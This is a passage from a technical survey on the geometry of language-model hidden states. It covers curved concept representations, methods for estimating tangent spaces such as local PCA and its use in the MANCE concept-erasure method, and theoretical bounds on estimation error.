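Therefore, a concept whose values form a loop has representations that form a loop, and a concept with two ends gives a curve with two ends. The theorem determines little else about a one-dimensional concept, because length along a curve does not determine how the curve bends. That depends on how similar distant values are. Suppose two character counts that differ by s have similarity exp(−s²/(2 · 15²)). The constant is then 1/15, so a range of 150 characters gives a curve of length 10. On a sphere of radius 1, a curve that stays in one plane through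 the centre turns back towards its beginning after a length of π, about 3.1, so the curve has to bend into more dimensions to keep distant counts dissimilar.

Gurnee and colleagues show that such a curve ripples when it has too few dimensions. They started with points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, and kept only the five main directions. The similarity between two points then fell below zero as the distance between them grew, before rising again. The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same pattern.

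The assumptions also hold for some straight features. If h = u + a·v, with u and v perpendicular, the states lie on a line as a varies. Scaling them to unit length turns the line into an arc, along which cosine similarity falls as the difference between values of a grows. Cosine similarities alone therefore cannot show that the original states are curved.

An ordered concept is likely to produce a smooth curve even if the states aren't arranged for any purpose. Suppose the state for each count were the state for the previous count plus a random step in thousands of dimensions. In a PCA of 150 such points, the first component traces roughly half a wave, the second a full wave, and so on. The k-th component holds about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first six hold 91%, not far below the 95% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The plot would also show a smooth curve. A smooth PCA plot is therefore mainly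 evidence that neighbouring values have similar states. The aligned attention heads are much harder to explain this way.

### What averaging removes

Averages of hidden states can lie close to a curve even when the individual states lie far from it. Suppose the character count explains 1% of the variance of individual hidden states and everything else explains 99%. Averaging 2,000 independent tokens at each count divides the other variance by 2,000, reducing it to about 0.05% of the original total, while the 1% from the count remains. The count then explains about 95% of the variance among the averages.

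Gupta and colleagues measured this effect for days of the week, using nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day. Even within the plane of the ring, states for the same day had a scatter of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. They then replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together without changing their arrangement. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, so the shift accounted for about seven-eighths of the variance. The seven days form a similar arrangement in each context, but its position depends on the context, so natural states for days do not lie on one fixed ring.

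### From one slice to the whole cloud

A shift of this kind is what one would expect if the model adds the contributions of separate concepts. Suppose that 40 independent circular concepts contribute to every hidden state:

h = Σ (cos θᵢ · uᵢ + sin θᵢ · vᵢ), with i from 1 to 40,

where the 80 vectors uᵢ and vᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1. If a researcher varies θ₁ and holds the other 39 angles fixed, the states trace a perfect circle with intrinsic dimension 1. The same experiment on each of the other concepts would find 39 more circles. Yet when all the angles vary, the cloud is a 40-dimensional surface in an 80-dimensional subspace.

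In this example, the whole cloud is an exact manifold, but it would be hard to detect from ordinary samples. Its reach is 1, and among 10,000 random states, the nearest neighbour of a typical state is about 6.9 away, much too far for the tangent space to be a good approximation. A researcher can sample one circle densely by holding the other 39 concepts fixed, but in natural text those concepts vary too.

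The 40 concepts could also be a small selection from a much larger set. Engels and colleagues propose a sparse-feature picture in which each feature can have several dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues analyse a similar sum of manifolds, though they do not claim that real networks follow it. In such models, finding another circle does not show how many concepts are active at once or whether the pieces join into one smooth surface.

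### The case for linear features

A defender of linear features can accept that all these curves exist and still doubt that methods need to follow them. If a curve lies in a six-dimensional subspace, six linear measurements recover a state's position in that subspace, and adding a fixed vector moves a state from one point on the curve to another. Gurnee and colleagues moved states this way when they swapped one average for another. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

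A straight path also stays close to the curve over short distances. On a circle of months, the midpoint of the straight line between two neighbours misses the arc by 3% of the radius. For neighbouring days it misses by 10%, and a line between opposite points passes through the centre. Sparsely active feature directions can approximate longer stretches of a curve. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten feature directions closely reproduce the curve through all 150 average states, with only two or three active at a time and mild kinks near each direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, Bhalla and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders spread a concept over more directions than its subspace has dimensions.

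In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue against the linear view by comparing two distances between hidden states. They trained networks to compress the states into a few coordinates and expand them again, then divided the length of the shortest path on the resulting surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. They treat ratios consistently different from 1 as evidence against linearity, but their ratio also depends on the scale of the coordinates. If the expansion doubled every length, a flat surface would have a ratio of 2. Their synthetic experiments, which control the curvature directly, are more informative. In these, curved edits clearly outperformed straight ones only when the curvature was high.

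One way to test how the model uses character counts is to place a hidden state halfway between the average states for 30 and 90 characters, well away from the curve. If the model reads the count from one linear direction, it should behave as though the line had about 60 characters. If it uses separate sparse directions for different counts, its predictions should mix those for 30 and 90. If its computation depends on states staying near the curve, its predictions should get worse in a way that matches neither a single count nor a mixture. For comparison, a point on the curve at 60, fitted without data from counts near 60, should produce the behaviour of a 60-character line.

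An informative version of the test would edit an early layer, because movement near the output can change the predictions smoothly whether or not the model represents the values in between. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) and other studies steer along fitted curves, but separating the explanations would require testing the straight midpoint and the held-out point. The test would also need to check whether natural states already occupy the midpoint. For days of the week, some states do lie inside the ring. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts that were undecided between two days, the states moved inwards along the spoke of one day, and their distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%.

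## How tangent spaces are estimated

Fitting a curve through the average states for a concept requires a researcher to choose the concept and produce examples of each of its values. A method that edits arbitrary hidden states must instead find the local directions of the surface around each state without labels. Local PCA is the standard tool for this.

### Local PCA by hand

Given a hidden state h and a reference sample of natural hidden states, local PCA estimates the tangent space at h as follows:

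1. Find the k reference states nearest to h.
2. Subtract their mean from each, and write the results as the rows of a matrix with k rows and D columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix. It gives a set of perpendicular directions, the right singular vectors, each with a singular value that measures how far the neighbours spread along it.
4. Keep the r directions with the largest singular values. They span the estimated tangent space, and r is the tangent rank.

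Suppose h is the origin in three dimensions and its four nearest neighbours are (1, 0, 0.1), (−1, 0, 0.1), (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0). All four lie on the shallow trough z = 0.1x², whose true tangent plane at the origin is the x-y plane. Their mean is (0, 0, 0.05), and subtracting it leaves the rows

(1, 0, 0.05), (−1, 0, 0.05), (0, 0.5, −0.05), (0, −0.5, −0.05).

The three columns of this matrix happen to be perpendicular to one another, so the right singular vectors are the coordinate axes and the singular values are the lengths of the columns. These lengths are √2 ≈ 1.41 for x, √0.5 ≈ 0.71 for y and √0.01 = 0.10 for z. With r = 2, local PCA keeps x and y and returns the correct plane.

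To project a vector v onto the estimated tangent space, put the r kept directions into the columns of a matrix B and compute BBᵀv. For v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the result is (0.6, 0, 0), which has 36% of the squared length of v. A method that allows only tangent movement would discard the rest. In high dimensions, projection usually removes far more. A random direction keeps r/D of its squared length on average, which is about 0.5% when r = 20 and D = 4,096.

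### Centring, distance and weights

Avitan and colleagues centre the neighbours by subtracting their mean, as do Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2021) in *Tangent Space and Dimension Estimation with the Wasserstein Distance*. Subtracting h instead changes only the smallest singular value in the trough, from 0.10 to 0.14. But if an edit moved h to (0, 0, 3) and the four neighbours stayed the same, subtracting h would put an entry of about −3 in the z column of every row. The singular values would be 5.9 for z, 1.41 for x and 0.71 for y. With r = 2, local PCA would then keep z and drop y, so the estimated tangent space would include the direction perpendicular to the surface.

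Noise can have the same effect. If each of 4,096 coordinates carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, h is about 0.64 from its noise-free position, and subtracting h adds the same displacement to every row. Centring on the mean avoids this, but the centred rows add up to zero, so k neighbours can give at most k − 1 directions.

The distance measure determines which states count as neighbours. In many transformers, a few coordinates have very large values and can dominate the choice of neighbours if straight-line distance is used. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can select neighbours that are much longer or shorter than h, and PCA then returns the direction of h as one of the main local directions. Scaling all states to unit length before PCA removes that direction, but also removes any information in their length.

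The estimate also depends on the reference sample. Neighbours from the same passage as h may differ from h mainly in their position in the text. For the number helix in the previous section, the nearest neighbours of 7 may be 17 and 27. Mabrok defines a tangent vector as an infinitesimal change in meaning, but local PCA finds the directions in which the neighbours vary most, which may not correspond to changes in meaning.

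Some versions of local PCA give nearer neighbours more weight. In the trough, suppose the two neighbours at a distance of about 1 get a quarter of the weight of the two at 0.5. The singular values become 0.71, 0.71 and 0.06, so the second is 11 times the third instead of 7 times. The weights help here because the curve has lifted only the more distant neighbours off the plane. *Manifold Fitting in Ambient Space* (Yao and Tan, 2019) uses plain PCA instead of an earlier method's iterative weighted PCA because plain PCA takes less computation.

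Weighting neighbours by distance makes less difference in high dimensions, where a state's neighbours are all at similar distances. On a 40-dimensional surface, the nearest neighbour is typically about 89% as far away as the hundredth. A Gaussian weighting whose width equals the distance to the hundredth neighbour would give the nearest only about 11% more weight than the hundredth.

### How many neighbours

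Too few neighbours give noisy directions, and too many bring in parts of the surface that have bent away from the tangent space. Lim and colleagues (who use every point within a fixed radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours) prove that local PCA works if the radius is small enough to ignore curvature and large enough to ignore noise, and if the ball still contains enough points. For a manifold of reach τ and noise that displaces points by at most s, their smallest permitted radius is

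√(2τs).

By Federer's bound, a surface with reach τ can depart from its tangent space at a point by up to ρ²/(2τ) at distance ρ from that point. This equals s, the distance by which noise displaces a point, when ρ = √(2τs). For a sheet with a reach of 10 cm and noise of half a millimetre, the radius ρ must be at least 1 cm.

Choosing a fixed number of neighbours, k, guarantees enough neighbours but makes the neighbourhood larger where states are sparse, whereas a fixed radius bounds the effect of curvature everywhere.

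When k is fixed, a smaller value makes the neighbourhood more local, but the effect weakens as the surface's dimension rises. On a two-dimensional surface, such as a sheet of paper, cutting k from 500 to 50 shrinks the ball's radius by a factor of 3.2. On a 40-dimensional surface, by the volume law, the same cut discards 90% of the neighbours but shrinks the radius by less than 6%. If the states have a few dozen dimensions, a k in the hundreds is therefore the better choice.

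A larger reference sample also helps only modestly. Tangent estimation needs no labels, so a researcher can collect as many hidden states as storage allows. A million states with 4,096 coordinates take about 8 GB at two bytes per number. But on a 40-dimensional surface, going from 7,200 states to a million at the same k shrinks the neighbourhood's radius by only about 12%.

Local PCA can also miss directions that matter to an edit. For example, the states for two values of a concept might lie on parallel sheets that are farther apart than a neighbourhood is wide. Each neighbourhood then contains states from only one sheet, so no estimated tangent space includes the direction between the sheets.

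### How many directions

One way to choose the rank r is to look for a gap between the singular values. In the trough, the first is twice the second and the second is seven times the third, which suggests r = 2. Random variation can hide such a gap. On a flat 30-dimensional surface whose directions are all equally important, the largest singular value from 60 random neighbours is about six times the smallest. With 600 neighbours the ratio falls to about 1.6, so a gap after the last real direction is much more likely to be visible.

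Another rule keeps the fewest directions that leave at most a share η of the variance unexplained. The variances in the trough are proportional to the squared singular values, which are 2, 0.5 and 0.01. Setting η to 5% gives r = 2, 25% gives r = 1, and 0.1% gives r = 3.

No single threshold suits every dimension or noise level. If 40 directions share the variance equally, a 5% threshold keeps only 38. With noise, the same threshold can keep far too many. The earlier example's noise of 0.01 per coordinate adds a total variance of 0.41 over 4,096 coordinates, compared with 0.95 for points spread evenly through a 40-dimensional ball of radius 1. With 500 neighbours, a 5% threshold would then keep hundreds of directions, most of them noise. Lim and colleagues' guarantee that this rule finds the correct dimension requires the threshold η to be below 1/(2D). For 4,096 coordinates that is 0.012%,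 so even very faint noise would have to fit within that share of the variance.

A researcher can also set r from a separate estimate of intrinsic dimension, such as one from TwoNN. This gives a single rank for the whole sample, which is too high in some places and too low in others if the local dimension varies. If noise inflates the TwoNN estimate, local PCA will keep noise directions.

A check on held-out neighbours can replace a fixed rule. The check splits the neighbours of h into two random halves, runs PCA on one half, and measures how much of the other half's variance lies along each resulting direction. A direction that reflects only chance in the first half should capture hardly any more variance in the second half than a random direction would. The check can't detect errors caused by curvature, because both halves lie on the same curved patch and tilt the estimate in the same way.

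### The estimator in MANCE

MANCE edits hidden states over 60 rounds, using local PCA to estimate their tangent spaces. In each round, a classifier supplies the direction that most changes its prediction of the target concept, and MANCE edits each state along the component of that direction in the estimated tangent space. Because the edits accumulate, MANCE re-estimates each state's tangent space every round.

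The method estimates the tangent space from the original, unedited states nearest to the state's current, edited position. If edited states could serve as neighbours, the estimate would gradually come to describe the edits. For example, if earlier rounds had flattened the cloud of states along one direction, PCA on the edited states would leave that direction out of the tangent space, even though natural states vary along it.

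Once a state has left the surface, its nearest natural neighbours come from the part of the surface closest to it. Centring the neighbours on their mean gives that part's local directions, so MANCE avoids the error in the example where h moved to (0, 0, 3). But projecting the next step onto those directions doesn't bring the state back to the surface.

Avitan and colleagues set the rank by running TwoNN once on the unedited sample and rounding the result up, with a minimum of 8 because TwoNN can return values of 1 to 3 on small or noisy samples. They report that the minimum made no difference in practice. MANCE then multiplies each tangent coordinate by its singular value, so directions with little local variation contribute little to the step, and the exact rank matters less.

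Avitan and colleagues do not report k, the number of neighbours. Their settings include a constant called k_min, but this is the minimum rank, which is 8. Keeping r directions takes at least r + 1 neighbours, so the rank implies a minimum for k. If the TwoNN estimates in their dimension check also hold for the layers they edited, that minimum is 35 to 54 for sycophancy and 366 to 462 for gender.

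The neighbourhoods can hardly be local in either dataset. Each language experiment used 7,200 training states, and on a 53-dimensional surface the nearest 54 fill a ball with about 91% of the radius of the whole cloud. For gender, 462 neighbours would be 6% of all the states. If k was smaller than r, the decomposition had at most k − 1 nonzero singular values, and multiplying by the singular values removed the surplus directions. With k = 50, for example, MANCE would have used at most 49 directions, whatever dimension TwoNN estimated.

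The projection restricts an edit more when the rank r is small relative to the number of coordinates D. The language models in the study have between 896 and 5,376 coordinates. At rank 34, the projection keeps 4% of the squared length of a random direction in the narrowest model and 0.6% in the widest. At rank 461, it keeps 51% in the narrowest and 9% in the widest. The tangent constraint at the higher rank in a narrow model therefore excludes only about half of the dimensions, which is a much weaker restriction than the term "manifold" implies.

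Repeating the estimate so often takes a lot of computation. With 7,200 states and 60 rounds, MANCE requires 432,000 decompositions for the training states alone. On gender data from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the most elaborate version took 475 seconds on one NVIDIA B200 processor, while a version that replaced the tangent step with full-space steps took 20 seconds. The local decompositions took up about half of MANCE's running time, and Avitan and colleagues expect a better implementation to be several times faster. Users also have to keep the reference states, because editing a new input requires looking up its neighbours among them.

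### Fitting a curved patch

Local PCA fits a flat patch to a surface that may be curved. On the trough, this causes no error at the origin, because the neighbours lie symmetrically around it and the curve lifts both sides equally. But if the sample ends at the origin, so that the neighbours have x between 0 and 1, PCA fits the average slope over that range and tilts the plane by 5.7°.

A quadratic fit removes this error. It takes the PCA plane as a first guess and models each remaining coordinate as a constant plus linear and quadratic terms in the plane's coordinates. The slope of the fitted surface at h gives the tangent. For the one-sided trough, this recovers the correct plane exactly. Yao and Tan fit a whole surface with such polynomial patches, an approach known as moving least squares, and assume that the intrinsic dimension is known. Chen, Li and Yao (2026), in *Estimation of Riemannian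 Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives*, credit Siu-Wing Cheng and Man-Kwun Chiu with showing in 2016 that a quadratic term improves the angular error from first to second order, meaning that the error shrinks with the square of the neighbourhood's radius instead of the radius itself.

A quadratic fit in d dimensions has 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2 coefficients for each remaining coordinate and needs at least that many neighbours. That means 6 for a two-dimensional surface, 231 for a 20-dimensional one and 861 for a 40-dimensional one. In practice, a stable fit would need several times more. For hidden states with a few dozen dimensions, the extra neighbours widen the ball only slightly. But if the ball already covers most of the cloud, the surface inside it may bend in ways that a quadratic cannot fit.

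### Estimates that use the whole cloud

Local PCA treats every neighbourhood separately, although nearby tangent spaces on a smooth surface should be similar. Several other methods use information from the whole sample.

Zhenyue Zhang and Hongyuan Zha published local tangent space alignment in 2004. The method runs local PCA around every point and records each neighbour's coordinates in the local tangent space. It then assigns every sample point d global coordinates that match the local ones as closely as possible, allowing each neighbourhood's local coordinates to be shifted, rotated and stretched. The global coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a large, sparse matrix with one row per sample point.

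The alignment combines tangent spaces estimated by ordinary local PCA into a global map, but doesn't correct errors in those estimates. Avitan and colleagues cite the method only for the local PCA step. The alignment also needs overlapping neighbourhoods and a surface that can be flattened into d coordinates. A circle can't be flattened into one coordinate, because any coordinate that runs around it must jump somewhere.

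According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Dhruv Kohli and colleagues (2025) estimate tangent spaces from the gradients of functions on the data. They connect neighbouring points into a graph and compute the eigenvectors of its Laplacian, a matrix that measures how much a function changes between connected points. The eigenvectors with low eigenvalues are functions that vary slowly over the surface. Their gradients point along the surface, so making several of them perpendicular to one another gives a tangent basis at each point. Each eigenvector depends on the entire sample, which should make the result less sensitive to noise in a single neighbourhood.

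The slowest waves may all vary in the same direction. On a strip ten times as long as it is wide, the first nine vary only along the length, so their gradients don't reveal the direction of the width. Hidden states whose variance differs greatly between directions resemble such a strip in many dimensions, and the method might need very many waves to find the narrow directions.

Diffusion geometry, which Iolo Jones applied to tangent spaces in 2025, also begins with an estimate of the Laplacian. It uses an identity that can be pictured as a random walk on the surface. The identity gives a D × D matrix that projects vectors onto the tangent space at h. Its entry for coordinates a and b is the average product of the displacements in those coordinates over many short walks of duration t from h, divided by 2t. On a flat horizontal sheet, the diagonal entries are one for x and y, and zero for z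 because the walker never moves vertically.

With a finite sample, the walk jumps between sample points, and shorter jumps are more likely. In its simplest form, the matrix is therefore a distance-weighted covariance of the neighbours around h, which makes the method close to weighted local PCA. Any advantage over weighted local PCA must come from how the method estimates and smooths the Laplacian. The method still needs enough nearby points for the walk to stay on the surface.

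### Derivatives of the density

Chen and colleagues estimate tangent spaces from the shape of the data's probability density. They assume that points are drawn uniformly from a smooth, compact manifold and displaced by Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The resulting density falls steeply away from the manifold but hardly changes along it.

The Hessian of the log-density, a D × D matrix of second derivatives, distinguishes tangent from normal directions. For a flat sheet at z = 0 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, the log-density is a constant minus z²/(2σ²), so the Hessian has eigenvalue −100 along z and 0 along x and y. The eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues span the tangent space. On a curved surface this holds approximately, with a gap of order 1/σ² between the tangent and normal eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues above the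 gap is the intrinsic dimension d, so d need not be known beforehand. If the density were known exactly, the error in the tangent space would be of order σ².

Estimating the density is much harder. Chen and colleagues smooth the sample with a kernel in all D dimensions, which adds an error of order

(log N / N)^(2/(D + 8)).

In three dimensions, this factor is about 0.28 for 10,000 points. In 4,096 dimensions it is still 0.99 after a billion points, so adding more points barely helps. The method would have to work in far fewer coordinates or get the derivatives another way. They could come from a diffusion model, a generative network that learns the gradient of the log-density of noisy data. Differentiating its output would give the Hessian without a kernel, but the accuracy would depend on how well the network had learned the gradient.

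The assumption of uniform density also matters. For a Gaussian cloud, the Hessian is minus the inverse of the covariance matrix, and its largest eigenvalues belong to the directions that PCA ranks first. The method therefore returns a high-variance subspace on such a cloud, whether or not there is a surface.

### Decoders and generative models

An autoencoder learns a surface directly. Its encoder network compresses each hidden state into r numbers, and its decoder network expands them back to D. As the r numbers vary, the decoder's output traces a surface of at most r dimensions. The derivatives of the output with respect to each of the r numbers are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian. Mabrok notes that for a smooth coordinate map, these columns form a basis of the tangent space.

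For the trough, a perfect decoder would be Φ(u, v) = (u, v, 0.1u²). The columns of its Jacobian are (1, 0, 0.2u) and (0, 1, 0), which span the x-y plane at u = 0 and a plane tilted by 11° at u = 1. After training, the estimate requires no neighbours, and computing the r columns takes about as much computation as r passes through the decoder.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee accurate derivatives. Suppose a trained decoder returns the correct height plus 0.01 · sin(100u). Its outputs are never off by more than 0.01, but at u = 0 the error adds a slope of 1, which tilts the tangent plane by 45°. A decoder also produces a smooth surface for any data, including crossing sheets or a shapeless cloud, so the fact that its surface has tangent spaces is no evidence that the data do. These problems also affect steering methods built on autoencoders, such as the label-free method that *Riemannian-Manifold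 Steering* (2026) proposes.

Another approach generates neighbours instead of searching for them. *GeoEdit* (2026) does this for images made by diffusion models. It adds small random perturbations to an image's latent vector, carries each perturbed vector through the model's deterministic flow from noise to data, and applies PCA to the outputs. This avoids computing the Jacobian of the flow or of the network behind it. Its bound on the tangent error applies when PCA keeps no more directions than the manifold has dimensions.

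The same idea could work for hidden states with a generative model trained on them. It would remove the main limitation of local PCA, because the generator could supply thousands of neighbours at any chosen distance from h. But PCA would then estimate the tangent space of the generator's surface. If the natural states form separate pieces, a continuous generator would also produce points between the pieces, and the tangent spaces at those points would describe states that the language model never produces.

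A researcher can obtain close neighbours of a hidden state by making small changes to the prompt. Gupta and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the day at the end of each excerpt with the six others. The resulting seven states share a context and span at most six directions after centring. They are natural states as long as the altered texts are ordinary ones, and each requires only one run of the model. However, they differ only in the directions that the chosen replacements vary, so they give the tangent space of a slice. Perturbing the input embeddings continuously would reach more directions, but it would use inputs that no text produces.

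### Choosing between them

Avitan and colleagues used only local PCA and left better manifold estimators to future work, so their results cannot show whether another estimator would improve erasure. The improvement from quadratic fits is a theoretical result about smooth surfaces, and the trough is a synthetic example with known tangents. Natural hidden states have no known tangent spaces to compare estimates with. Researchers could still test estimators on synthetic clouds with realistic sample sizes, noise and numbers of active concepts, such as the sum of 40 circles in the previous section, and compare each estimator's output with the true tangent. They could also run the estimators on real hidden states and compare how much of the variance of held-out neighbours each one captures at the same rank.

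## How accurate a tangent estimate can be

Local PCA always returns a subspace, even when it has few neighbours or the surface bends sharply. Several groups have proved bounds on how far this subspace can be from the true tangent space. Most of these bounds guarantee nothing at the dimensions and sample sizes typical of hidden states, but they show what causes the error, and simpler formulas give its approximate size.

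### Principal angles

Suppose the true tangent plane of a sheet is the x-y plane, and local PCA returns the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, cos 18°, sin 18°). Both planes contain the x direction, and the estimated plane is tilted by 18° about it, so their principal angles are 0° and 18°.

If the columns of matrices A and B are orthonormal bases for two d-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the d principal angles between the subspaces. "The" principal angle usually means the largest, which is the largest angle between any direction in one subspace and the closest direction in the other.

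The projection matrices P and P̂ of the two subspaces give the same information. The maximum length of (P − P̂)v over unit vectors v is the sine of the largest principal angle. Aamari and Levrard (2017) state their errors as this sine in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*.

Two random subspaces are nearly perpendicular when the ambient dimension is high. For 40-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, even the smallest principal angle is about 79°. An estimate whose largest principal angle to the true tangent space is 45° is therefore far better than chance, although half of the squared length of its worst direction lies outside that space.

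### Noise against curvature

PCA's estimate of a tangent direction tilts when the neighbours' tangent and normal coordinates vary together. Suppose the neighbours have variance 1 along a tangent direction, variance 0.2 along a normal direction, and covariance 0.1. The estimate then tilts by ½ · arctan(2 · 0.1/(1 − 0.2)), or 7°. If the normal variance were 0.8, the same covariance would tilt it by 22.5°. The error depends on the covariance divided by the gap between the variances. The Davis–Kahan theorem extends this principle to whole subspaces.

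The gap depends on the size of the neighbourhood. In a small neighbourhood, the tangent variance is small but the noise is not reduced, so the gap closes. In a large one, curvature moves the neighbours off the tangent space, and the variance this causes grows like the fourth power of the radius, while the tangent variance grows only like the square.

Kaslovsky and Meyer (2018), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, turn this trade-off into a bound. For k neighbours within a radius ρ, and noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, it is approximately

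‖P − P̂‖ ≤ (2√2/√k) · A/G, where

A = K₁ρ³ + σ√(d(D − d)) · (σ + ρ/√(d + 2) + √K₂ · ρ²/((d + 2)√(2(d + 4)))),

G = ρ²/(d + 2) − K₂ρ⁴/(2(d + 2)²(d + 4)) − σ²(√d + √(D − d)).

The left side is √(2 Σ sin²θᵢ), where the θᵢ are the principal angles. The first term of the gap G is the variance in each tangent direction when points fill a d-dimensional ball evenly, and the other two terms subtract the effects of curvature and noise. A measures the chance covariances between tangent and normal coordinates, which shrink like 1/√k. K₁ and K₂ measure curvature. For a bowl that bends with radius R in every tangent direction, towards a single normal direction, K₁ = √d/R and K₂ = 2d/R².

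No radius makes G positive unless

K₂σ² < (d + 4)/(2(√d + √(D − d))).

Kaslovsky and Meyer call this a geometric uncertainty principle, because it prevents noise and curvature from both being large. For the bowl with d = 40 and D = 4,096, it requires R to be more than about 16σ. This requirement is weak, since the noise displaces each point by about 64σ in total. But in the analysis, neighbours are selected by their noise-free positions, which can't be observed, so it leaves out the difficulty of finding the right neighbours.

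Tests of the bound used three-dimensional surfaces in 20 dimensions, with 1.25 million points. On a flat surface with noise, the error fell steadily as the number of neighbours grew. On a curved surface without noise, it rose until the estimate contained a direction perpendicular to the tangent space. With both noise and curvature, it fell and then rose. The radius that minimised the bound gave an error within about half a degree of the lowest achievable.

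Choosing the radius this way requires a good estimate of d. On a four-dimensional surface where the best radius was about 0.45, Kaslovsky and Meyer recomputed the radius with wrong dimensions from 1 to 7, and some of the results were close to the size of the whole surface. Errors in the noise level and moderate errors in curvature mattered much less. The sensitivity to d is a problem for hidden states, whose dimension estimates range from under ten to several hundred.

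The bound is also loose in high dimensions. For a flat surface with d = 40, D = 4,096, and noise in each coordinate equal to 5% of the standard deviation along a tangent direction, the theorem's conditions require at least 2,600 neighbours.

### Sampling conditions with and without constants

Tyagi, Vural and Frossard (2012), in *Tangent Space Estimation for Smooth Embeddings of Riemannian Manifolds*, ask how close the samples must be and how many are enough when there is no noise. They draw points whose tangent coordinates are uniform between −ν and ν. If κ is the largest principal curvature in any normal direction, their conditions are

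ν of order 1/(√D · d · κ), and k of order d² log D/t²,

where t sets the permitted error. A space with four times as many coordinates therefore halves the permitted width. They measure error by the angle whose cosine is the product of the cosines of all the principal angles. This is stricter than it looks: 40 principal angles of 5° each count as 31°.

The factor √D arises because Tyagi and colleagues limit curvature separately in each normal direction. The surface can bend by up to κ in each of the D − d normal directions, and with 4,056 of them the total curvature can reach about 64κ. Aamari and Levrard instead bound the reach, which limits the total curvature, so their rates don't depend on the ambient dimension. Tyagi and colleagues can also drop the √D from the width if the surface is exactly quadratic and its bends in different normal directions are uncorrelated, so that no single direction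 dominates. The number of samples they need then grows like D log D.

Their second theorem covers surfaces that are not exactly quadratic, where the estimate stays biased however many samples there are. A cubic term lifts one side of the surface and lowers the other, which tilts the estimated plane. A quadratic surface causes no such bias, as the trough in the previous section showed. On the curve z = 0.1x³, whose tangent at the origin is horizontal, PCA over the range from −1 to 1 gives a tilt of 3.4° even with infinitely many points. Halving the range reduces the tilt to 0.9°.

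These conditions contain unspecified constants, so they give no actual sample sizes. Lim and colleagues calculate every constant. For a surface of reach τ sampled with uniform density, and noise that displaces points by at most s, their theorem guarantees a largest angle of at most θ if the radius satisfies

√(2τs) ≤ ρ ≤ τ · sin θ/(928 · d · (d + 2)^(3/2))

and the sample is dense enough. (The theorem as printed omits τ from the upper limit, but the proof includes it.) Uneven density lowers the limit further.

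The constants are very large. For an accuracy of 10° on a sphere with a radius of 10 cm, the neighbourhood can extend only about a micrometre. Guaranteeing that accuracy at every sample point with 95% confidence takes about 4 × 10^20 points. In practice, if 3,000 points were scattered over the sphere, a typical point would have about 30 others within 2 cm, and local PCA on those 30 would usually be off by about 1°.

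For d = 40, the permitted radius is 1.7 × 10^−8 times the reach. The lower limit on ρ must also stay below the upper limit, so the noise can be at most 1.5 × 10^−16 times the reach, about the size of rounding errors in double-precision arithmetic. No set of hidden states could meet this condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an estimate can still be good when they are not met.

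### Convergence rates

Aamari and Levrard ask how quickly the error of the best possible method falls as the sample grows. Their answer depends on the smoothness of the surface, measured by the number β of derivatives that stay within fixed bounds. Without noise, and up to logarithmic factors, the error shrinks like

(1/N)^((β − 1)/d).

They prove that a local polynomial fit achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it uniformly over such surfaces. For β = 2 the fit reduces to local PCA, and the rate is (1/N)^(1/d). Each additional derivative allows the polynomial's degree to increase by one. The table gives the factor by which the sample must grow to halve the error, and the number of polynomial coefficients per normal coordinate.

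| Local fit | β | Factor, d = 2 | Factor, d = 10 | Factor, d = 40 | Coefficients, d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (local PCA) | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 41 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 2 | 32 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 861 |
| Quartic | 5 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 1,024 | 135,751 |

Smoothness can in principle offset high dimension, but the polynomials soon have more coefficients than there are neighbours to fit them.

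If noise displaces points by at most s, the error bound for a radius ρ is, up to constants, the larger of ρ^(β − 1) and s/ρ. For local PCA, these terms are equal when ρ is proportional to √s, which agrees with the minimum radius of Lim and colleagues. The bound holds even if the noise pushes all the points the same way, so it doesn't include any reduction in error from averaging over points. Aamari and Levrard's lower bound suggests that a better method exists when the noise is large.

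They also show that a minimum reach is necessary. If two parts of a surface can pass arbitrarily close to each other, no sample is large enough to tell which part a point belongs to. For every estimator, the average sine of the worst-case error over such surfaces is at least 1/2 (the sine of 30°). This holds even if the surfaces are arbitrarily smooth everywhere.

Most of this theory assumes a surface without edges. *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (Aamari, Aaron and Levrard, 2021) proves that local PCA still achieves its rate of (1/N)^(1/d), up to logarithmic factors, when the surface has a smooth edge. This matters in high dimensions because most points lie near the edge if the surface has one.

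### Assumptions that hidden states may break

| Result | Surface | Sampling | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaslovsky and Meyer | Exactly quadratic near the point; d known | Uniform in the tangent plane; noise-free base point known | Gaussian, equal in every direction |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Quadratic or smooth; d known | Uniform in the tangent plane; base point known | None |
| Lim and colleagues | Smooth and compact; d known | Independent; density positive and gradually changing | Any, up to a maximum length |
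| Aamari and Levrard | Closed, with β bounded derivatives and a minimum reach; d known | Independent; density between two positive limits | Perpendicular to the surface, up to a maximum length |
| Aamari and colleagues | Edge allowed; minimum reach for surface and edge; d known | Independent; density between two positive limits | None |

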